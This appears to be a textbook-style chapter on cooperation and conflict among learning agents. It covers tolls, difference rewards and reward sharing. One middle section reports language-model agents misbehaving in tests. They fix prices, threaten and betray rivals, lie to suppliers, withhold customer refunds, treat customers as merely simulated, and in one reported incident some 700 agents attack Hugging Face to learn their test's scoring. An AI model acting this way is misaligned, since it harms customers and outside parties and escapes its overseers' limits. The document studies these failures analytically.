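Pigou's two roads are also a potential game. Drivers want less travel time, so here the function falls with each selfish change. If x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, then

Φ = 60(1 − x) + 30x².

Φ is lowest when everyone takes the narrow road, at 30, compared with 37.5 when half of them do. But the average trip is shortest when drivers split evenly, at 45 minutes, compared with 60 when they all take the narrow road. The minimums differ because Φ counts the time each driver would face on joining the road but leaves out the externality, which is the delay to drivers already there.

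### Factored rewards

To tell whether an agent's selfish improvements help the group, we have to compare its private reward with the common good. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer called an agent's private reward *factored* if it rises and falls with the common good when only that agent's choice changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to defecting gains 1 while the two players' total reward falls by 2, so competition is harmful if that total is the common good. Giving the players a common reward removes this conflict, provided that the reward measures the common good.

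Private rewards can also be factored when they differ. If a high fence stops leaves from blowing between two gardens, each robot can earn a reward for its own lawn alone, because clearing one lawn raises the total without harming the other. Without the fence, the same reward is not factored when a robot blows more leaves next door than it would otherwise have left on its own lawn.

Whether coordination is benign or harmful depends on whose welfare we count. When the pricing algorithms keep their prices high, each increases its own long-run profit and the sellers' joint profit, but total welfare falls once we include the buyers.

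### How much self-interest can players keep?

A reward either passes or fails Wolpert and Tumer's test. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a game is from passing. In its model, players agree in advance that each will keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation is still the best choice, whatever the others do.

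In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 and costs the other 3. After the exchange, the player keeps s of the gain and bears 1 − s of the loss, so defecting changes its reward by

s × 1 − (1 − s) × 3 = 4s − 3.

This is negative when s is less than 3/4.

At exactly 3/4, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If each keeps slightly less, for example 70%, the table becomes:

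| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| A defects | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Now A earns 0.2 more by cooperating, whatever B does. The exchange achieves this by making each player bear enough of the harm it causes the other, without adding any reward to the game.

With more players, each must give up a larger share of its reward. Willis and colleagues extend the game to n players by having each cooperator provide 3 points, split equally among the other players. The self-interest level is then 3/(n + 2), or 3/5 for three players and 1/4 for ten. Each player receives only a small part of any other player's reward, so it has less reason to avoid harming that player.

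Players can keep more of their own rewards if each affects only one neighbour. Suppose ten gardens form a ring, and each robot blows leaves only into the next garden, with the same payoffs as above. If the owners exchange rewards equally with all nine others, they can keep at most a quarter of their own rewards. If each owner shares only with the neighbour whose robot blows leaves into their garden, they can keep three quarters, however many gardens there are.

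The level doesn't predict how often players will cooperate. Stag Hunt has a level of 2/3, lower than the prisoner's dilemma, even though mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium in Stag Hunt. This is because the measure requires cooperation to be the best choice even against a defector. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a defector gains 1, while the other player loses only 2, so the first player has to bear more of that loss before it prefers to cooperate.

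### Levels in larger games

Games with hundreds of steps have too many possible policies to list, so researchers can't calculate the level exactly. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with agents that kept all of their own reward, adding one at a time until the game had its full number, then gradually reduced the share each agent kept. Their estimate was the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best result.

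They used this method on three games. Besides the orchard, they tested a version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up and a mushroom game.

The table compares two of their estimates with the exact levels for the prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows how many times more an agent values a point of its own reward than a point earned by one other agent.

| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Weight on own reward |
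|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Orchard | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 2.5 |

The orchard and Clean Up have much lower levels than the two-player prisoner's dilemma, mostly because they have more agents. The orchard is about as demanding as the seven-player prisoner's dilemma, or slightly more so, and Clean Up is more demanding.

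In the orchard, the group's average total reward rose from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean the river full-time. It picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others collected.

These estimates come from five training runs per game, which tested only a few shares. When the researchers started with agents that had only played alone, the group learned to cooperate even when agents kept slightly more than the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimate is therefore closer to the level needed to break an established selfish pattern than to the level needed to prevent one.

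The mushroom game gave a more surprising result. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points split equally among all five agents, so the agent that eats it immediately gets only 0.4. This looks like a social dilemma.

Yet exchanging rewards did not help. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. Green turned out to be the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents trained with all five players from the start still ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, because the benefit of green ones came many steps later. Their main problem was failing to find a policy that would have helped them individually, although they appeared to be competing.

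### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same objective but choose actions that don't fit together.
- *Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing.
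- *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

This kind of conflict does not require hostility. The report gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. If many assistants did this, restaurants would appear full while tables stood empty, and most diners would be worse off.

Failure to cooperate and unwanted cooperation need different responses. The pricing algorithms would score highly on measures of cooperation among the sellers, but helping them communicate or trust each other would probably make things worse for buyers.

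According to the report, as AI systems become more capable, better communication and reasoning about others should reduce miscoordination, but greater ability can make conflict and collusion worse. Two experiments are consistent with the second claim. In the pricing experiment, algorithms kept prices high only when they had enough memory and foresight to make retaliation worthwhile. In Gathering, agents with larger networks attacked more.

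Some cases are hard to classify. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. This case, which the report mentions as an amusing example of collusion, seems better described as a feedback loop between two badly designed rules. It is hard to see how either seller could have gained from a price that nobody would pay.

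### Applying the tests to games and traffic

The table applies these ideas to the earlier cases. The third column covers only the total for the agents, and the fourth lists others who may gain or lose.

| Case | Do interests conflict? | Do selfish improvements raise the agents' total? | Others affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering with scarce apples | Yes | No | None | Conflict |
| Wolfpack with a large bonus | Little | Usually | The prey | Useful coordination for the wolves |
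| Cars that all keep right | No | Yes | Other road users | Useful coordination |
| Ten cars learning between two routes | Very little | Yes, once most use the better route | Human drivers | Miscoordination |
| Pigou's two roads | Partly | Only until half the drivers use the narrow road | Residents | Conflict |
| Smith's signal and drivers | Partly | The signal's changes do, if routes stay fixed | Residents | Conflict |
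| Pricing algorithms | Partly | Yes, over many periods | Buyers | Collusion |

Smith's example shows why one should not test a single system in isolation. The signal passes a test that holds the drivers' routes fixed, but capacity falls when drivers change their routes in response to the signal.

The same selfish choice can also help or harm the group depending on the situation, as in Pigou's road example, where drivers who switch to the faster road help the group at first but harm it later.

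### What the tests leave out

The tests require an agreed measure of the common good. Willis and colleagues use the sum of all rewards, but they note that a different measure can change which games count as dilemmas. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how well its worst-off members do. By that standard, the prisoner's dilemma no longer meets Willis and colleagues' definition of a dilemma, which requires that one more cooperator always improves the result. When both players defect, the worst-off player gets 1, but if one of them switches to cooperating, that player gets 0.

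The sum also doesn't measure fairness. Willis and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's rewards are three times as large as the other's, so mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. An exchange of rewards that makes cooperation the best choice can leave them with 6 each. One could call this fair because the rewards are equal, or unfair because the first player gives up 3 points. The self-interest level can't be used to decide between these views, or to decide whether a third person's interests should count.

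The tests also don't account for how hard each behaviour is to learn. In the orchard, agents that shared their rewards equally had identical interests, yet they still collected less than a single agent working alone. They would all have earned more if one had used the policy it learned alone while the other six stood in a corner, but they did not find that solution.

In a similar example from traffic, the altruistic cars in Csömör were rewarded for reducing everyone's travel time, yet they made the average trip longer. A simplified version of the choice between two routes is a potential game, so cars that switched one at a time, each knowing which route was faster, would eventually settle on their routes. In the experiment, ten cars learned at once, and with most of the algorithms they never settled on their routes.

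## Do agents built on language models behave the same way?

The pricing algorithms and the apple gatherers began with no knowledge of their task and learned from the rewards they received, whereas an agent built on a language model begins with habits from earlier training. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic first trained the model on internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to be an assistant that follows a written set of values. A model like this can negotiate, and can name the law against price fixing, before it runs a simulated shop.

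An agent built on a language model gets its goal in words, for example from a prompt that tells it to make as much money as possible. The model usually doesn't learn from its score during the test, so the prompt partly replaces the reward that trained the game-playing agents.

Agents built on language models can also write to each other, so one can propose a minimum price in its first email. The pricing algorithms settled on high prices without communicating, which took them hundreds of thousands of periods.

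When agents built on language models do harm, the cause could be the instruction, a training signal, the presence of competitors, or a combination of these. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the rest fixed, for example by giving the same model the same prompt but no rivals.

### Tuning a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product and wrote competing sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different personality, chose between two pitches. The researchers trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of the pitches.

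The other two tasks worked the same way. In one, the models wrote campaign messages from the biographies of real candidates, and in the other they wrote social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for misconduct. The table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Misconduct | Model | Before tuning | Tuned on winning messages | Also tuned on audience's thoughts |
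|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
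| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten rows. In one sales pitch, a tuned model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Misconduct fell only for Llama on social media under the second kind of training, where disinformation dropped by more than a quarter even though the tuned model won more often.

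Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that figure comes from the other version of the training. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

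El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful, so the training signal is a more likely cause of this behaviour than the instructions. The audience's choice was a proxy reward that did not measure whether a message was true, so a false detail that attracted customers counted in a pitch's favour.

Yet deception did not always help. After training on winning pitches alone, Qwen misrepresented products over 50% more often but won only 50.08% of its contests against the untuned model, where 50% is a tie. Perhaps training on persuasive text makes a model add confident details whether or not they help it win.

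It's also unclear how much competition contributed. During training, both pitches came from the same model, so a company could collect the same signal without a rival by testing two of its own advertisements. The main comparison, between tuned and untuned models, doesn't isolate the effect of competing. A better control would be a model tuned on pitches picked at random, or on customer ratings of one pitch at a time.

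El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions from Llama before and after tuning. Participants preferred the tuned model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to people, though this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests models on a longer task, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, exchanging 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries fail and some customers demand refunds. The model is scored only on its final bank balance.

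In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which makes price wars likely.

The prompts put heavy pressure on the models to make money. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Manthorpe (2026) reported that the prompt told that model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. *Andon Labs*, an unofficial page of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that the prompt for a later Arena test included a threat to shut down agents that made too little money. Neither account mentions an instruction to fix prices.

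Several models did so anyway. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed to coordinate and then raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed prices. The pricing algorithms had learned through trial and error to punish price cuts, but Opus 4.8 could make a written threat before a rival cut its price again.

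In June 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Fable 5 in the Arena with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across five runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, so the evidence that they differ is suggestive but not strong.

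Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But it devoted more than twice as large a share of its emails to coordination, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Why an agreement invites betrayal

In July, Andon Labs ran a round with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

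A TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026) describes one attempt at a cartel. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

An invented example shows why a cent mattered. Suppose 300 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192, so the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma.

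As with the pricing algorithms, retaliation could make such a price cut unprofitable, but there is less time to retaliate near the end of the simulated year.

The table shows how the three models did. The balances come from TechFeed, and the other figures from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
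| Final balance | About $7,400 | About $7,000 | About $3,200 |
| Truces broken across all runs | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Refunds paid | $655 | $8.54 | Not given |

A broken truce deceives the other sellers, but it can help customers by lowering prices. Treating it as the same kind of misconduct as a false statement to a customer hides this difference.

Withholding refunds hurt customers directly. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty. Sol paid the refunds and still finished first. If both refund totals cover the same six runs, matching Sol's payments would have cost Opus 5 only about $108 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance.

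TechRepublic also gives Opus 5 a record average of $11,182 and attributes it to competition, but TechFeed identifies that figure as the average from the version without rivals. The figure therefore can't show that breaking truces was profitable.

### Instruction, training or rivals?

The instruction to maximise money probably contributed to the misconduct in the vending tests. A model asked to run an honest business at a reasonable profit would have less reason to overcharge customers or ignore their refund requests. But the instruction can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5.5 refused every proposal to fix prices that Fable 5 made in the same runs. The two models likely behaved differently because of differences in their earlier training.

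Andon Labs suspects that training environments have rewarded bad behaviour, and that the models then justify it. Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". The tests show this pattern in the model's written reasoning, but not which part of its training produced it.

The single-player version could serve as a partial control. Price fixing can't occur there because it needs at least two sellers, but a model can still lie to suppliers or ignore refund requests. If models did these things just as often without rivals, competition would not be the cause. A model doesn't need a real competitor to tell the kind of lies that Opus 5 told when it invented competing bids while negotiating with suppliers, or that Fable 5 told when it falsely claimed to a supplier that another distributor had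 quoted less.

A more useful control for price fixing would keep the rivals and change the prompt. One version could forbid agreements with competitors, and another could remove the threat of shutdown. If the agents stopped forming cartels in either version, designers would know which part of the prompt had encouraged price fixing.

### Auctions and common pools

Language models have colluded in auctions as well as when running vending machines. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes eight-round auctions in which every participant was a language model. Each agent had a private valuation and could message the others. Every model tested used the messages to agree on price floors and enforce them, although the prompt did not suggest it.

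The competing agents had an opportunity to collude because they could all gain by agreeing. The instruction did not directly cause that collusion, and the auctions did not train the models to collude. Running the same auctions without messages would show whether the agents needed to communicate to collude.

In a *public goods game*, players cooperate by contributing to a common pool. Suppose four players have 10 points each. The game multiplies every contribution by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four players, so a player who contributes a point gets back only 0.4.

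| | A contributor ends with | A player who keeps everything ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 16 | – |
| Three contribute and one keeps everything | 12 | 22 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 10 |

A player ends up 6 points better off by keeping its 10 points than by putting them in the pool, whatever the others do. A player who benefits from the pool without contributing is called a *free-rider*.

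*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. A model that works through the payoffs may calculate that contributing loses it points, while one that answers immediately may default to sounding helpful. If so, reasoning would expose a conflict already present in the rewards, much as larger networks made it easier for agents in Gathering to learn to attack.

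But reasoning can also lead a model to contribute rather than free-ride. If the same players meet repeatedly, a model could work out that contributing now may encourage others to contribute later. It could also conclude that the person who set up the game wants the group to do well.

One control for this kind of experiment would give a single player the whole multiplied pool. Contributing 10 points would then return 16, so any sensible player would contribute everything. A model that still kept its points would have misunderstood the game, so its low contributions in a group would not be good evidence of selfishness.

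### When models cooperated or refused

Some models behaved well under similar pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down collusion in Vending-Bench and wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs did not find in it the deception or attempts to gain power over competitors that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

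Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors, but the failures that Andon Labs lists have little to do with honesty. The model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its prices high after sales had stopped. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, possibly because it then lost track of earlier information less often.

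When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so mainly to avoid punishment. In one case it wrote that raising prices with a competitor was risky and probably against the rules. A model that behaves well for this reason may stop when it expects no penalty. In July's Arena round, the simulated management answered complaints with an automatic reply and took no action, so being reported carried little risk for the models.

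Changing the prompt can help. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a separate test of how AI systems manage other AI systems, explicitly telling the models not to use coercion reduced the worst escalations in every model tested. Similarly, the models that wrote programs for Gathering produced peaceful ones when they were shown how equally the agents shared the apples.

But El and Zou's models became more deceptive despite instructions to be truthful. One difference is that El and Zou trained their models, while the coercion test changed only the models' input. An instruction may be enough to steer a model's existing behavior but too weak to counteract training that rewards the opposite.

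Good results in one kind of test do not guarantee good results in another. Opus 5 received the best alignment rating of any Anthropic model to date in the company's automated audit, which came out in the same month as the Arena round in which the model broke 11 truces. Both results can be accurate, because the audit covered a much wider range of behaviour, and a model may behave well in most situations but badly in a long competition for money.

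These are also no longer the newest models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Willison (2026) mentions Claude Fable 5.2. The earlier results are a poor basis for predicting how the newer models would behave, because Opus 4.8 appeared to be an improvement and Fable 5 a partial reversal less than two weeks later.

### Do the models know it is a test?

One objection to the vending experiments is that the models may know that nobody will get hurt. Manthorpe reported that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 noted that messages about prices were allowed "in this sim". A person who bankrupts a friend in a board game is not necessarily a dishonest trader, and a model that behaves dishonestly in a simulation might not do so in a real business.

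Recognising a test could also make a model behave better than usual, if it expects someone to check its actions. So we can't assume that the simulations exaggerate the danger. Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions the simulation with runs in which it doesn't, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

A related objection is that the models are imitating stories from their training text, which probably contains many accounts of price wars, ruthless traders and businesses fighting to survive. A prompt that mentions rivals and threatens shutdown could lead a model to continue in the same style. This would help explain why several models tried to form cartels so readily, but not why GPT-5.5 always refused, since its training text presumably included similar stories.

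Both objections are weaker against *Moloch's Bargain*. The models faced the same tasks before and after tuning, so any tendency to recognise a test or imitate a story was probably present at the start. The objections don't explain why misconduct usually increased after tuning.

Even if a model is right to believe it is in a simulation, a company that later gives it a real shop may not be able to change that belief. An agent that treats real customers as simulated ones could withhold their refunds, and they would lose the money whatever its reason.

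### The July 2026 incident

Agents in a test can also harm people outside it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

The agents helped one another towards a shared aim, so this was coordination rather than conflict. The coordination was harmful because it imposed a cost on a company that had not agreed to take part.

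## Which changes to rewards or rules make separate systems work together?

Most remedies for an externality make each participant bear some of the harm it causes others. A city can do this by charging drivers, and designers of learning agents can do it by changing the agents' rewards. Another approach is to train or control all the systems together.

### Tolls

In Pigou's example, selfish drivers all take the narrow road, although an even split would give the shortest average trip. A toll on the narrow road can produce that split if it equals the delay each driver there imposes on the others. When a share x of the drivers use the narrow road, that delay totals 60x minutes.

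At an even split, this is 30 minutes, so the city charges a toll that drivers value the same as 30 minutes of their time. A driver on the narrow road then spends 30 minutes driving and pays a toll worth another 30. The total equals the 60 minutes on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching.

The average trip falls to 45 minutes, but each driver's travel time plus toll is still equivalent to 60 minutes. Naroditskiy and Steinberg point out in *Maximizing Social Welfare in Congestion Games via Redistribution* that this kind of pricing uses a crowded resource efficiently, but the money collected reduces welfare unless someone pays it back. The toll raises the equivalent of 15 minutes per driver, averaged across both roads. If the city divides that money equally among all the drivers, each driver's total falls to the equivalent of 45 minutes. Refunding only the drivers who paid would cancel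 the toll.

The city also has to know how delay grows with traffic. If it grows linearly, the right toll is the current trip time minus the time on an empty road, which is easy to measure. But if the narrow road takes 60x¹⁰ minutes, the right toll is ten times that difference. If the city used the linear rule here, 93% of drivers would take that road, and the average trip would take 32 minutes instead of about 17.

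Real congestion charges are cruder than this. Stockholm tested a charge for driving into or out of the city centre from January to July 2006, with higher rates at busy times. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, mostly returned when the trial ended, and fell again when the charge became permanent in 2007. The city had also added buses for the trial, but the repeated pattern is good evidence that the charge itself reduced traffic, though it doesn't show that the price matched the delay each driver caused.

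Charging money also favours richer people. If one driver would pay €20 to save half an hour and another only €5, a €10 toll moves the second driver to the wide road, even though the first may be willing to pay more only because they are richer.

### Difference rewards

Designers of software agents can include the cost to others in the reward instead of collecting money. A *difference reward* gives each agent the common result minus what the result would have been without that agent:

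Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G measures the common good, z is the situation all the agents produce, and z₋ᵢ is that situation with agent i removed.

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any choice it makes that raises G raises its reward by the same amount. The reward is therefore factored, in Wolpert and Tumer's sense. Much of the other agents' effect appears in both terms and cancels out, so an agent can learn more easily from its own choices.

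In Pigou's example with 1,000 drivers, let G be the negative of the total travel time. When 500 drivers use the narrow road, each adds about 60 minutes to the total, and half of that is delay to other drivers. The difference reward for each driver on the narrow road is therefore about −60. A driver on the wide road also gets −60, so the difference reward creates the same incentive as the toll.

A difference reward might also have helped the altruistic cars in Csömör, because it would have kept the same goal and removed some of the noise from other cars' choices. The researchers did not test one.

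Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008), in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, simulated commuters who chose when to set off on a single road. Each time slot had a limited capacity, and drivers who did not get through stayed on the road into the next slot. In a harsher version, crowding also reduced the number who got through. With a capacity of 250, about 205 of 300 drivers got through, but only about 90 of 500.

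Drivers who tried only to arrive at their own preferred times overfilled the popular slots and got stuck, and the results for the city were poor. When their reward was modified to take account of the delay they caused, drivers did well by the city's measure and also arrived closer to their preferred times.

### The problem of the missing driver

To calculate a difference reward, designers need to know what would have happened without the agent. In the commuting model, removing one driver could change the traffic in several later slots. Tumer and colleagues therefore used an estimate:

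own timeliness − a penalty for each extra slot spent on the road

Timeliness is e^(−(a − t)²/b), where a is the arrival slot, t is the preferred slot, and b controls how quickly timeliness falls as a moves away from t. The penalty for each extra slot is the timeliness the driver would have had by arriving in that slot.

Suppose a driver wants to arrive in slot 5 and b is 4. If it sets off in slot 4, gets stuck and arrives in slot 5, its timeliness is 1, but the estimate subtracts 1 for the extra slot, so it scores 0. If it sets off in slot 3, when the road is clear, it arrives two slots early and scores 0.37 with no penalty. Training therefore favours the earlier departure. Tumer and colleagues say the estimate is accurate when traffic is already close to the best arrangement, so it may be less reliable in heavy congestion.

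*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) simulated air traffic control with agents that were each responsible for one point in the airspace and set the spacing between aircraft passing it. Personalised rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with a global reward. In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow* (Tumer and Agogino), agents could also delay departures and reroute aircraft, and the reduction was up to 80%. Both figures are best cases from a simulator.

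Rerunning the simulation with each agent removed in turn could take 1,000 extra runs for 1,000 agents. *Multiagent Learning for Black Box System Reward Functions* (Tumer and Agogino, 2009) introduced two estimates that speed up the calculation roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Performance was 44% better than with a shared team reward.

The calculation is simpler if removing a driver changes only the number of cars on the roads they used. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) used this shortcut in a small network with three routes, some of which shared a stretch of road. Each agent needed only the traffic counts for its own route. But the shortcut assumes that the other drivers would have kept to their routes. If they or the traffic signals would have responded to the driver's absence, as in Smith's example, the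 reward leaves out the effects.

### Penalties for inequality

An agent's reward can also depend on how its earnings compare with those of others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use to describe human behaviour:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

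Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is another agent's, N is the number of agents, and each sum covers all the other agents. The α term penalises an agent for having less reward than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. The researchers compare these terms to envy and guilt. Since agents collect apples at different moments, the formula uses running totals in which older rewards count for less.

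"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" reports experiments with groups of five agents trained in versions of the river-cleaning game Clean Up and the apple game Harvest. Agents could fine each other, and each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the recipient. The best results came when the penalty for earning less than other agents had a weight (α) of 5 and the penalty for earning more had a weight (β) of 0.05.

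| | Penalty for being ahead (β) | Penalty for being behind (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Large improvement; two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with only one such agent |

In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this gives the others more apples. In Harvest, an agent that is behind can fine those that pick too much. With α at 5 in a group of five, each point of another agent's lead lowers its reward by 1.25 points, so it benefits from giving up 1 point to remove a lead of even a few points.

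The penalties stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. Overpicking brings an immediate reward, but the damage appears much later, so it is hard for an agent to learn from that damage. Prompt penalties give the agent an earlier signal.

Agents with only the β term are easy to exploit because they have no penalty for being behind. A selfish partner can leave them to clean the river while it picks the apples. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and found that the method worked in Clean Up only when such agents made up a large part of the group.

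The α term gives agents a reason to resist exploitation, but it can be wasteful. Each fine takes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, and the Harvest groups lost a large part of their earnings to fines. In a separate two-player game, one agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button to destroy whatever the richer one had not yet collected. With the α term, the poorer agent pressed it, although it gained no apples by doing so.

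Too much concern for others can also reduce the harvest. Guo and colleagues trained agents to aim for a particular balance between their own rewards and other agents' rewards. In the Harvest games, strongly altruistic agents sometimes left apples for others to pick, so more apples went to waste.

### Sharing rewards

Agents can also exchange parts of their rewards, as in calculations of the self-interest level. Guo and colleagues tested several amounts of sharing. The first column below shows how much an agent values a point earned by one other agent, compared with a point of its own. The other columns show the average return.

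| Value of another agent's point | Clean Up | Coop Mining | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 | 446 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 727 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 741 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 729 | 342 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 | 726 | 505 |

In Clean Up, partial sharing did better than a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward helps an agent learn which of its actions were useful. With a common reward, an agent can also do nothing and still benefit from others' work. But Gift Refinement needed a full common reward, so designers can't choose one amount of sharing for every situation.

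### Contracts and incentive payments

A contract changes the payoffs only when somebody breaks it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose the players agree that a defector gives the other player 2 points. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 2 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from also defecting. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, as it would be with any transfer greater than 1.

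Agents can reward each other without a separate agreement for each situation. In *Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange* (MATE), they send each other tokens that count as reward. The tokens have a fixed value, so they can become too small to matter if the other rewards grow.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a three-step method to solve this problem.

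1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The software adds the lowest difference to the first agent's reward, and each neighbour's own reward changes in the opposite direction.

If one agent repeatedly gets 4 by exploiting another that gets 0, the difference is −4, so the exchange leaves the exploiter with 0 and gives the other agent 4. If both agents earn the same, their rewards stay the same.

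The table shows how each method changes one player's reward in the prisoner's dilemma. The contract uses a payment of 2, and the MATE tokens are worth 1.

| | Both cooperate | Cooperates with a defector | Defects against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Inequality penalties (α = 5, β = 0.05) | 3 | −20 | 3.8 | 1 |
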